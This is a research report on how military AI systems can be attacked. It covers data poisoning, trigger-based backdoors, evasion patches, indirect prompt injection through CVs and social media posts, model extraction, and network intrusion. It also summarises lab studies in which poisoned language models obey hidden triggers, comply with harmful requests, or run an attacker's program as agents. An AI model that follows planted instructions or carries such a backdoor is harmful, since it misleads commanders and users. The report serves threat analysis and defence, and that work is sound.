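# Security threats to military AI from hostile states and criminals, and the case for trusted data

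## Military AI systems and the ways they can be attacked

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in satellite pictures, steer drones, propose targets to commanders and answer staff questions. Nearly all of these systems use machine learning. Engineers run a program over many examples, rather than writing out rules for recognising a tank, and the program adjusts a model, which is a set of numbers known as parameters, until the model's answers fit the examples. This gives an enemy targets that older weapons did not offer: the examples, the finished model, and any pictures or text the model receives in service.

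The attackers considered here are foreign governments and criminals. From here on, this report uses "hostile state" for a government that acts against the armed force in question, whatever its general conduct. The term replaces "rogue state", which is common in public debate. American officials made that label popular in the 1990s for countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The State Department dropped it in 2000 in favour of "states of concern", and the next administration brought it back. International law contains no such category, and critics object that Washington applied the label to its adversaries but not to friendly governments that behaved in similar ways. The label also fits this subject badly because Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, names Russia and China as the adversaries that have put substantial resources into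 cyber warfare, and neither was on the original list.

### Four kinds of military AI

An object detector takes in a picture and returns labeled boxes. The best-known military detectors came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Some drone footage from Iraq and Afghanistan was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven's detectors make a first pass over satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each potential target. Human analysts remain responsible for confirming the labels.

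Drone guidance systems put a similar ability on the aircraft itself. Ukrainian forces fly attack drones that carry Skynode S, a guidance computer from the company Auterion. The pilot picks a target in the video feed, and in the last seconds of flight the software follows it from frame to frame and steers towards it, with no analyst checking the picture. This lets the drone finish its attack even after jamming has cut the radio link.

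A decision-support system gathers data and proposes assessments, targets or plans to a human commander. The US military's main one is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven and runs on software from the data company Palantir. It puts many feeds on one map, including the detectors' output, radar, signals intelligence, troop records and supply status. US Central Command's deployment drew on 179 data sources in 2024. A user can select a detected target, compare the available strike assets by distance, fuel and time, order the strike and watch its effects. CSIS notes that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the system to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The smaller staff probably makes the system less secure, because there are far fewer people handling the data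 who might notice that something in it is wrong.

Use of the Maven Smart System is spreading quickly. Every US combatant command was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a Pentagon official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The government owns the platform, and contractors operate it in unclassified, secret and top secret versions, according to Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026).

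Chat assistants reach even more people. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Google's Gemini came first. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok followed on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. Anthropic's Claude, which has powered the language functions of the Maven Smart System, is absent because of a dispute over contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and a federal judge ruled against the label in August 2026. By late September the portal had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to a Pentagon official cited by Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more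 than 2 million users in one week*.

### One image, from sensor to recommendation

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs a mobile missile launcher. The image goes to a data store, where an annotator, perhaps a contractor's employee, draws a box around the launcher and labels it. The labelled image joins many thousands of others in a training set. A training program runs each image through the model, compares the model's output with the annotator's label and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Lohn (2020) stresses in *Hacking AI*, a Georgetown University primer, that this procedure cannot separate patterns worth learning from those that are not, so the model picks up whatever the data contains.

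Anyone who can change the training images or their labels can change the model. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. An intruder in the data store might relabel launchers as lorries. Lohn points out that there are also less conspicuous methods. Attackers can alter the public datasets that developers use as a starting point, or create a false precedent and wait for the victim to collect it. For example, if an antivirus program keeps learning from new files, an attacker can first release harmless code that resembles the planned malware. The program learns that such code is safe and then lets the malware through.

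Crude poisoning makes a model worse at its job, and testers may notice. A backdoor, or trojan, is harder to catch because the model performs normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, gives the example of a small square of white pixels that makes a model output the attacker's chosen label (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The trigger has to be rare in normal use, since a common one would spoil the model's everyday results and raise suspicion. It need not be visual. Lohn imagines an attacker who poisons a parts-ordering system so that a shipment of more than 10,000 screws to Kazakhstan halves the next month's delivery of tank oil to Syria. In both cases the attacker has to plant the backdoor and later trigger it.

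The armed force may also inherit a backdoor from the model it builds on. Developers often start with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that is usually commercial and trained largely on public data, and adapt it with their own examples. The datasets, pretrained models, software, hardware and firms behind a system make up its AI supply chain. An attacker who compromises any of them may not need to break into a military network.

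An evasion attack alters the input to a model already in service so that the model errs. Lohn demonstrated this on a photograph of Healy Hall, a Georgetown building. A common image classifier first labelled it a castle, with 85.8 per cent confidence. After changes that a person would find difficult to notice, the same classifier labelled it a triceratops, with 99.9 per cent confidence. Lohn edited the image file directly, but an enemy trying to fool a detector that identifies launchers in drone video is more likely to control the launcher than the file, and so has to paint a pattern on the launcher or cover it with a printed patch. That is much harder. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, observe that the disguise can fail if a single frame from one badly shaded angle reveals the launcher.

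If the detector works, the launcher appears in its yellow box and the detection goes to the decision-support system. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe what might happen next. The software combines satellite imagery, intercepted communications and civilians' social media posts about military movement nearby. It shows analysts a ranked target list, with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm, and on request it pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the system offers a revised plan that uses only the assets already on station but has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. A person still authorises the strike, but the software has shaped that decision through the targets, estimates and plans it presented.

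Military AI systems now take in text, which exposes them to indirect prompt injection, where an attacker places instructions in a document so that a language model will read and obey them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring tool to disregard its orders and approve the application. A social media post could carry a similar line into a targeting system. GenAI.mil has comparable openings because it accepts uploaded files and draws on web pages, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). Its users also deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents, programs that can take actions as well as write, within six months of the launch,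 by the count of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO). Agents increase the possible damage because the worst case, according to David C, is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools that the model operates.

Model extraction requires only the ability to query a trained model many times. By recording enough inputs and outputs, attackers can build a close copy of the model or learn something about its training data, which is a serious problem if that data is classified. (Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for theft of a model's design and parameters and list attacks on training data separately; here it covers both.) Attackers can also use a copy to perfect an adversarial patch in private before they try it on the original.

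Attackers can use stolen passwords or faulty software to break into computers anywhere along the chain. This ordinary network intrusion is often the first step towards another attack. An intruder can rewrite a training set, or break into the firm that designs a drone and learn how its model works without going near the drone.

Security specialists group attacks on AI systems by the harm they cause. An attack on integrity makes a system give wrong answers, an attack on confidentiality makes it leak information, and an attack on availability slows or stops it.

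| Attack | What the attacker has to reach | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Training pictures, text or labels | Integrity; also availability, if the model becomes useless |
| Backdoor | Training data, code or the model itself, and later the live input | Mostly integrity |
| Evasion | The scene or the live input | Integrity |
| Indirect prompt injection | A document, web page or message that the model will read | Any of the three |
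| Model extraction | The model's question-and-answer interface | Confidentiality |
| Network intrusion | Any connected computer in the chain | Any of the three |

Researchers pay the least attention to attacks on availability, perhaps because blocking access to a computer is an old method. But an attack on the AI that manages logistics, to use Saltini's example, could leave units short of supplies at a critical moment.

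### Why a learned flaw resists patching

Programmers can usually fix a vulnerability in conventional software by correcting a few lines of code and sending every user the same patch. This also works for the ordinary code around an AI model, but Lohn and Hoffman explain that it rarely works for the model itself, because data shaped the model's behaviour and there is seldom a single faulty line to correct. The flaw lies in how a great many parameters jointly respond to certain inputs.

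The closest equivalent to a software patch is to change the data and retrain the model, which is expensive and may only partly work. Lohn and Hoffman cite a competition to harden image classifiers against subtle alterations. The winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and alterations still fooled it more than half the time. Those figures are now old, but the problem remains. Vassilev and colleagues found in 2025 that widely used learning algorithms still lack the kind of security proof available for some cryptographic algorithms. Developers adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

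Fixing one vulnerability can also create another. A defence against alterations that hide a tank may make it easier to cause false detections where there are no tanks. And since many users adapt a model to their own data, a repair to the original may not suit every version in service.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the model reads. It resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary web form. Web developers spent years fighting SQL injection and beat it by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model can't separate them this way because it receives its instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next fragment. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy and advises designers to limit what the system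 can do.

For similar reasons, Lohn puts more hope in the surrounding system than in the model. If a car's camera misreads a stop sign, its radar may still detect crossing traffic and the car may still brake. With a poisoned model, developers can also discard the bad examples and retrain from scratch on clean data, but only if they know which data is clean.

### Four properties of data

"Trusted" data can refer to data's provenance, integrity, truth or currency. Provenance is the record of where the data came from, who handled it and what they changed. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data without authority since it was recorded, which cryptographic hashes and signatures help to check. Truth means that the data describes the world correctly, including the label in the case of a training image. Currency means that the description is still correct.

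The picture of the launcher could have some of these properties and lack the rest. Even if its record is complete and nobody has altered the image, the label is false if the launcher was an inflatable decoy that the enemy had parked by the wood. If the launcher was real but left on Tuesday, the label was true when the annotator typed it, but a strike on Thursday would hit an empty field or whoever has since moved in. An anonymous post from a nearby village may be right despite having no provenance. A file with a well-documented origin may have lost its integrity because an intruder edited it after the last entry in the log.

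"Integrity" can be confusing here because it refers both to data being unaltered and to one of the three harms. A photograph of a launcher with a deceptive pattern on its roof has perfect data integrity, because the camera recorded what was there and nobody changed the file. The pattern still makes the detector give the wrong answer, so it counts as an integrity attack on the system. Checking the file for alterations would not reveal the attack.

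## Analyses of hostile states and criminals as attackers

The attacker determines whether an armed force should worry more about a painted launcher or a corrupted training set. Security analysts therefore start from a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and what they know. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, add cost, because attackers rarely bother with an attack that costs more than it brings in. Strategists have had few public cases of attacks on military models to study, so most of their forecasts extrapolate from attacks on other computers or from laboratory experiments.

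### Who would attack, and why

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, lists the actors who might corrupt training data. The table keeps the actors that matter most to an armed force and also covers other kinds of attack.

| Attacker | Aim | Access and skill | Patience | Likely attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Learn how enemy systems work, then make them fail in a war | Its own hackers, spies and laboratories | Years | Intrusion, theft and some poisoning in peacetime; decoys, evasion and jamming in war |
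| Group working for a state | Pay or political sympathy | Technical skill, plus commercial reasons to handle public models and data | As long as the sponsor pays | Intrusion; planting bad models or data in public repositories |
| Criminals | Money | Stolen passwords and bought malware; little knowledge of military models | Little | Theft, extortion, sale of access |
| Aggrieved insider | Revenge | Legitimate access | Little | Crude damage to data or labels; leaks |
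| Recruited insider | Money, conviction or fear | Legitimate access and a foreign service's guidance | Years | A subtle backdoor; theft of the model |

In *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), US Army Reserve officer Scott Pleasants names China, Russia and Iran as the most likely state attackers. China formed its Cyberspace Force in April 2024 and prioritizes disabling the networks an enemy uses to make decisions. Iran has attacked infrastructure that other governments leave alone, though its AI skills lag. Pleasants's main precedent is an attack by Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence (the GRU). Its hackers spent months studying the control software of Ukrainian substations, and in October 2022 they used that software to trip circuit breakers while Russian missiles struck Ukrainian cities.

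Pleasants expects the same method against AI because it is deniable, long-lasting and short of open war. The precedent shows that a hostile state will prepare for months and time a cyber attack to support a military one. It is much weaker evidence about poisoning, because Sandworm used ordinary intrusion, breaking into a network and giving orders to the machines there.

Criminals need something they can turn into money. They can sell stolen files, or sell working passwords to other criminals, and a firm locked out of its own computers may pay to get back in. A corrupted targeting model earns them nothing unless a government has agreed to pay for it. They would have to learn how a secret system works, wait for an army to train on their data, and then convince the customer that they caused some later mistake. They would also make an enemy of a military intelligence service. The models Hershkovitz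 does expect criminals to poison are mostly financial, such as a fraud detector that learns to overlook certain transactions or a trading program that misprices risk.

Criminals can still be useful to a state. A gang that breaks into a drone manufacturer to demand a ransom can sell the same access to an intelligence service, which then has a way in that is hard to trace back to it. Hershkovitz thinks such arrangements are becoming common but offers thin evidence. Hershkovitz links NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017, to "semi-criminal affiliates" of Russia, but the American indictment cited in support charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The claim that criminals already rent out "data poisoning-as-a-service" relies on a blog post.

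Insiders already have the access that other attackers must gain. Hershkovitz distinguishes employees with a grudge, who tend to do obvious damage, from those recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who can plant a small flaw and leave it for years. The recruit is probably the most dangerous attacker in the table. A contractor who labels drone images, for example, knows what the training set contains and which mislabelled images would pass for honest mistakes.

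### Poisoning without a break-in

Hershkovitz's central argument is that poisoners, unlike hackers, don't usually have to get into a protected network, because they can leave corrupted material where developers are likely to collect it and bring it inside. Defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public foundation models (train them further on their own data), so a poisoned model can end up in classified work.

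The same poisoned source can reach many users. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *Chinese Data Strategy and Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Staheli (2026) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory warned that many leading American developers draw a substantial share of their training data from the same few collections of web pages. Staheli called this a data monoculture. A large poisoning campaign against those collections could affect models from several developers at once, so an armed force that buys from three suppliers as a precaution might get the same flaw from all of them.

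Hershkovitz's other main point is that poison can lie dormant until a crisis. The trigger might be a pattern painted on the attacker's vehicles, a kind of radio interference that occurs only in combat, or a request that staff would type only during a particular mission. None of these would turn up in peacetime, even in routine tests. When the model did fail, the failure would look like ordinary error, since models often lose accuracy as conditions change from those in their training data. Hershkovitz sees this as a problem for deterrence, because a government can't threaten to punish sabotage it hasn't found.

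Dormancy also causes problems for the attacker. Someone who plants a backdoor today has to guess which model an army will use years from now and hope that the backdoor survives every round of retraining in between. The attacker usually can't test it on the real system. A general would take a large risk by planning an assault around a flaw that may have disappeared.

### How low the barrier is

Hershkovitz calls the barriers to poisoning "remarkably low," mainly on the grounds that a few hundred corrupted samples can change how a model behaves. Even if that number is correct, the attacker still has to get the samples into the right training set.

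Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who build or run AI systems in industry. The results give some idea of how often outsiders can reach training data. Outsiders had no access to it in 71.6 per cent of cases, and it was public in only 6.6 per cent. A backdoor attacker usually needs access to the finished model's inputs as well, and only 4.7 per cent of respondents gave outsiders access to both. Academic research has often assumed extensive access to training data. In 20 of 32 papers on backdoors, the researchers altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training set.

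Other answers in the survey support Hershkovitz. Almost half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) fine-tuned models from third parties. Among those who kept outsiders away from their training data, about one in six had taken more than half of it from public sources. An attacker could have corrupted that material before they collected it.

These were civilian firms, mostly in Europe and North America, and they answered before armed forces had adopted language models on a large scale. The figures don't apply directly to military systems, but they suggest that the barrier depends on which system the attacker targets. A staff assistant built on a commercial model relies on training data that includes a great deal of text anyone could have written. A detector trained on classified drone video is far less exposed to the public, so an outsider would probably need a spy or a network intrusion to poison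 it.

Skill matters as well as access. Lohn made many versions of the castle-to-triceratops attack in an afternoon, none longer than 20 lines of code, but Lohn had an exact copy of the model. Making an unfamiliar model fail in one chosen way is harder, and poisoners often have to train their own model to find out whether the poison works.

Hershkovitz is right about untargeted attacks. Almost anyone can put false material on the web, and some of it will end up in somebody's model. It is harder to make a particular army's detector miss a particular vehicle on a particular day. The samples have to reach the right training set and get past its filters, their effect has to survive later training, and the right sensor has to pick up the trigger. The attacker may never learn which of these steps failed. Only a state, or someone with a state's help, is likely to manage all of them.

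### Conti's case for American poisoning

In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti argues that the United States should secretly poison the military AI of adversaries such as China and Russia. The legal basis would be Title 50 of the US Code, which covers operations abroad that the government doesn't intend to acknowledge. The president would have to formally approve each operation and notify Congress. Intelligence agencies would lead, with technical help from the Pentagon, and the work could begin in peacetime.

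Conti wants to poison the enemy's data so that enemy drones misidentify American vehicles and enemy reconnaissance software misreads terrain. Conti claims only that poisoning would make such errors more likely. Conti also sees a benefit if the enemy merely suspects poisoning, because commanders who distrust their targeting software may go back to slower human methods. The surest way to poison the data would be to recruit an engineer who works on the enemy's systems, but Conti concedes that this is also the hardest and riskiest way. Alternatives include placing agents in laboratories or military contractors, and adding small distortions to the data over a long period.

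Conti admits that adversaries are developing the same methods, and that the United States is particularly exposed because its military and defence firms rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. In 2020, Lohn used a similar observation to argue for restraint, reasoning that the United States has the most to lose if AI is insecure and that attacks on AI could put off the researchers its national security agencies want to hire. Lohn accepted that adversaries would make their own decisions whatever the United States did. Their disagreement is largely about whether American restraint would influence anyone else, and neither offers much evidence.

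The legal objections start from how data spreads. Conti would choose military targets, such as a model that identifies military vehicles, and design triggers that work only in military situations. The Lieber Institute's *Poisoned Wells Before The War* disputes that this would contain the damage. Contaminating an armoured vehicle's fuel does limited harm to civilians, but modern datasets mix civilian and military material, and organisations reuse and share them. Poisoned data can therefore spread into civilian infrastructure or humanitarian systems and be extremely difficult to remove.

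International law wouldn't necessarily treat poisoning as an armed attack. Most cyber sabotage would fall below the threshold for a use of force, according to the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, though other legal limits on what states may do to each other would still apply. If one side tricks the other's AI into striking the wrong place, either could be the attacker in law, so it is also unclear who is responsible for the results. Kwik, in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, proposes settling this by asking what harm was foreseeable.

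Escalation may be the most serious objection. Conti expects that some adversaries would keep using a degraded system, and counts the resulting misfires and delays among the benefits. But a misfired weapon can hit a village or a neutral ship. Conti acknowledges that an adversary might then blame the United States, and recommends careful targeting and an information campaign prepared in advance. Discovery of the poisoning could also lead to escalation. Conti classes poisoning as "preparation of the environment", the military term for groundwork that makes later operations easier. A government that found an American backdoor in its targeting software during a crisis would have good reason to conclude that an attack was coming.

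### What Chinese officials and officers say

Chinese officials mostly present their country as the victim. The Ministry of State Security warned in August 2025 that polluted training data was a risk to national security, as Zou (2025) reported in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*. The ministry cited research in which a training set with 0.01 per cent false text raised harmful outputs by 11.2 per cent. It also feared that false text written by AI would enter later models' training data. The security authorities issued another warning in April 2026, according to Global Times' *China's state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026). That same week, an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026), described a covert Chinese trade in planting false data and backdoors in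 large models, and foreign interference that added to the danger.

These warnings are weak evidence that foreign governments are sabotaging Chinese AI, because Chinese officials use the word "poisoning" broadly. China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026) traces how official writing ties the term to ideology and to "attacks by hostile forces". In December 2025 the Ministry of State Security warned the public about models biased towards Western perspectives. By that standard, a true and unaltered document could count as poison because of its viewpoint.

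Chinese military writers discuss poisoning as something to do to an enemy. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes their concept of "counter-AI warfare", which the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, set out in May 2025. It has three targets, and PLA Daily recommended hitting them together:

- **Data.** Troops feed the enemy junk or corrupted examples, and use coatings and emitters to give a vehicle the radar, heat and even engine vibration of a different one.
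- **Algorithms.** Specially made inputs confuse the enemy's models or send them on fruitless searches.
- **Computing power.** Missiles or hackers strike data centres and communication links, while electronic noise ties up whatever computers remain.

Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) also listed data pollution and backdoors among their techniques in a 2024 study. Defense One describes exercises that used more traditional deception. At the Zhurihe training grounds in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. This misled the other side's AI-assisted targeting without any tampering with its training data, and that side's guns revealed their positions by firing. It had lost more than half of its fire units by the time the controllers stopped the exercise. Chinese companies sell equipment for such deception, including full-size inflatable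 radar vehicles with moving parts.

China's armed forces are vulnerable to the same kinds of attack. Their leaders hope that AI will let them catch up with the United States or overtake it, according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. That would make them more dependent on AI, and FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) suggests that American and allied forces could exploit this dependence with cyber attacks, jamming and deceptive inputs. Data poisoning may be harder because, as Staheli notes, China's leading laboratories have more control over how they generate and collect their data than American developers, who rely heavily on the open web.

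### Ordinary intrusion as the easier route

Much of the research on attacking AI is mathematical. The attacker calculates a gradient, which shows how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly, and uses it to find the smallest alteration that produces a mistake. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that a cyber attack on the AI part of a system is often more practical. Without calculating a gradient, an intruder with access to the right computer can alter the model's parameters, slow the system down or flood its operators with false alarms.

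Smith and Ingram find vulnerabilities at every stage of development. Files in some common formats for sharing models can run hidden code when a developer opens them. Compression is another weak point. A drone can't carry the powerful computers used to train a model, so engineers shrink the model by storing its parameters with less precision. Researchers have built models in which this step activates a backdoor, so a test of the full-size version could miss it.

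*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector. Real attackers normally can't see how the detector works internally, and simple changes made without that knowledge are much easier to produce.

Smith and Ingram's comparison assumes that the attacker already has access to the network, which is a large assumption on a battlefield. An enemy soldier can't log in to a drone's guidance computer but can hang a net over the tank the drone is looking for. Intrusion is probably easier against a supplier, a data store or a staff assistant, while deception is probably easier against a sensor at the front.

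Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give a formula for when defenders benefit from a model that resists tampering. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy *A*, attackers have tampered with a share *p* of its inputs, and making it resistant lowers its accuracy by *z*. If all errors are equally harmful, the resistant model is worth having only when *z* is less than *p* × *A*. With 95 per cent accuracy and tampering in 1 per cent of inputs, the resistant model has to be more than 94.05 per cent accurate, even before counting the extra cost of training it. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should instead rely on ordinary measures, such as cryptographic signatures to protect training data.

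An armed force may get a different answer from the same equation, because some of its errors are more harmful than others. If a mistake that the enemy causes is ten times as harmful as a routine one, the resistant model is still worth using at accuracies down to about 86 per cent. The share of hostile inputs is also unlikely to stay at 1 per cent, since the enemy will choose when to raise it.

### Predictions that evidence can check

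If Hershkovitz is right about the barrier, experimenters should be able to corrupt large models with very little data, and the corruption should survive both further training and normal testing. If Smith and Ingram are right, attacks on AI companies should mostly involve stolen passwords, malicious software and leaked files, and rarely poisoned training sets, and the criminals behind them should be after money. In wartime, armies would probably turn to decoys, jamming and strikes on data centres well before they used backdoors, because the simpler methods require no access to the enemy's model.

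Dormant sabotage is harder to check. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, found no public case as of 5 August 2026 in which someone had hidden a malicious rule in a population of AI agents and later triggered it to cause widespread destruction. That is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor that works as intended leaves nothing to report until its trigger appears. The lack of known cases would be more reassuring if government testers could show that they reliably find backdoors planted as a test.

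The analyses also lead to different conclusions about how much trusted data would help. If most attackers work through public sources, records of where data came from should stop many of them. Such records should be much less effective against a recruited employee, whose false labels would be recorded under a genuine name.

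## Laboratory experiments on poisoned training data

Hershkovitz's claim that poisoning is easy depends on several steps, from getting false material into a training set to keeping it hidden from the people who check the data. Researchers have tested these steps, but seldom all in one experiment, and mostly on language models rather than military detectors.

Laboratory experiments on poisoned training data usually report two figures: the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker has corrupted, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacked model does what the attacker intended. Both can mislead. One per cent of a small set of drone pictures may be a dozen files, while one per cent of the text used to train a large language model is billions of words. An attempt may be a single question to the model or 32 tries at the same question.

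### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider with very little money could get false material into a training set.

One attack relies on expired web domains. Many large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive and might breach copyright. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list was compiled. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve a different image under the original caption. At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least that share of every dataset in the study, and about 0.6 per cent of the most exposed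 one, a face dataset from 2014.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, answering every one with an error message. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent, of their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time.

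Attackers could also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia. Wikipedia takes these twice a month, copying the articles in a predictable order. If an attacker edits an article just before it is copied, the false text stays in the snapshot even after volunteers repair the live page. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict when an article would be copied to within half an hour. Using 18 months of editing records, they estimated that an attacker could corrupt 6.5 per cent of English articles this way. They made no edits, and their estimate does not account for the bans and rate limits that would stop most mass editing. Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Across languages, the median estimate was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. An armed force that wants a model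 to read a less common language may therefore depend on data that is easier to poison.

The maintainers of six datasets have since published hashes, digital fingerprints that let a downloader reject a changed picture, and the most popular download tool can now check them. Turning on this check blocks the expired-domain attack, but three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Carlini and colleagues also suggested snapshotting Wikipedia articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while editors review it. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't record whether they changed the procedure. Carlini's team searched two of the image datasets for signs of earlier expired-domain attacks. The only suspicious domain they found belonged to a speculator who used it to show advertisements.

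Attackers can also plant text in comment sections, which is less precise but requires no purchases. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would get through each stage between a web page and a training set. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of about 182,000 pages. When they planted comments in saved copies of pages, the software that extracts text kept 71.9 per cent of them, and the filters that remove low-quality pages then let 5.5 per cent of those through. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which ordinary comment-spam software can do. This was a simulation with one publicly available set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones.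 Many sites also block automated comments in ways that a saved copy of the page doesn't show.

### The 250-document study

Graf and colleagues chose 250 because of the best-known poisoning experiment so far, which Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must corrupt a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. That would make large models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text.

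Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave larger models proportionally more text, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce nonsense.

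The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, a score that is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged writing, and the poisoned models finished training with increases above 200. Larger models may need no more poisoned documents because they can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

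In smaller experiments with other behaviours, the team again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. In one, they taught a model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They also poisoned the fine-tuning data of two finished assistants, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the result.

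Gibberish is easy to measure, but producing it is a weak form of attack. A staff officer whose assistant starts answering in nonsense will notice at once and stop using it, so the main study demonstrates an attack on availability rather than a way to mislead anyone. The models were also raw text predictors, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages in which developers turn such a predictor into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

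In its account of the study, Anthropic plays down the value of the number to attackers. It argues that their main difficulty has been getting any particular document into a training set, and that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

A year later, a team that included two of the same researchers tested whether poisoning survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from web text, and then put models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters through clean versions of the later stages. The finished models were agents that carry out typed commands on a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

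With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the backdoor survived all the clean training, but how often it worked depended on the trigger. A string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, worked on 10.5 per cent of test requests to the largest model. A file path containing a particular company's name, which an employee there might type during ordinary work, worked on 92.7 per cent. The poisoned agents almost never ran the program without a trigger, and they scored about as well as clean agents in tests of ability. The file-path trigger is close to the dormant trigger that Hershkovitz feared, a request that staff would type only during a particular mission.

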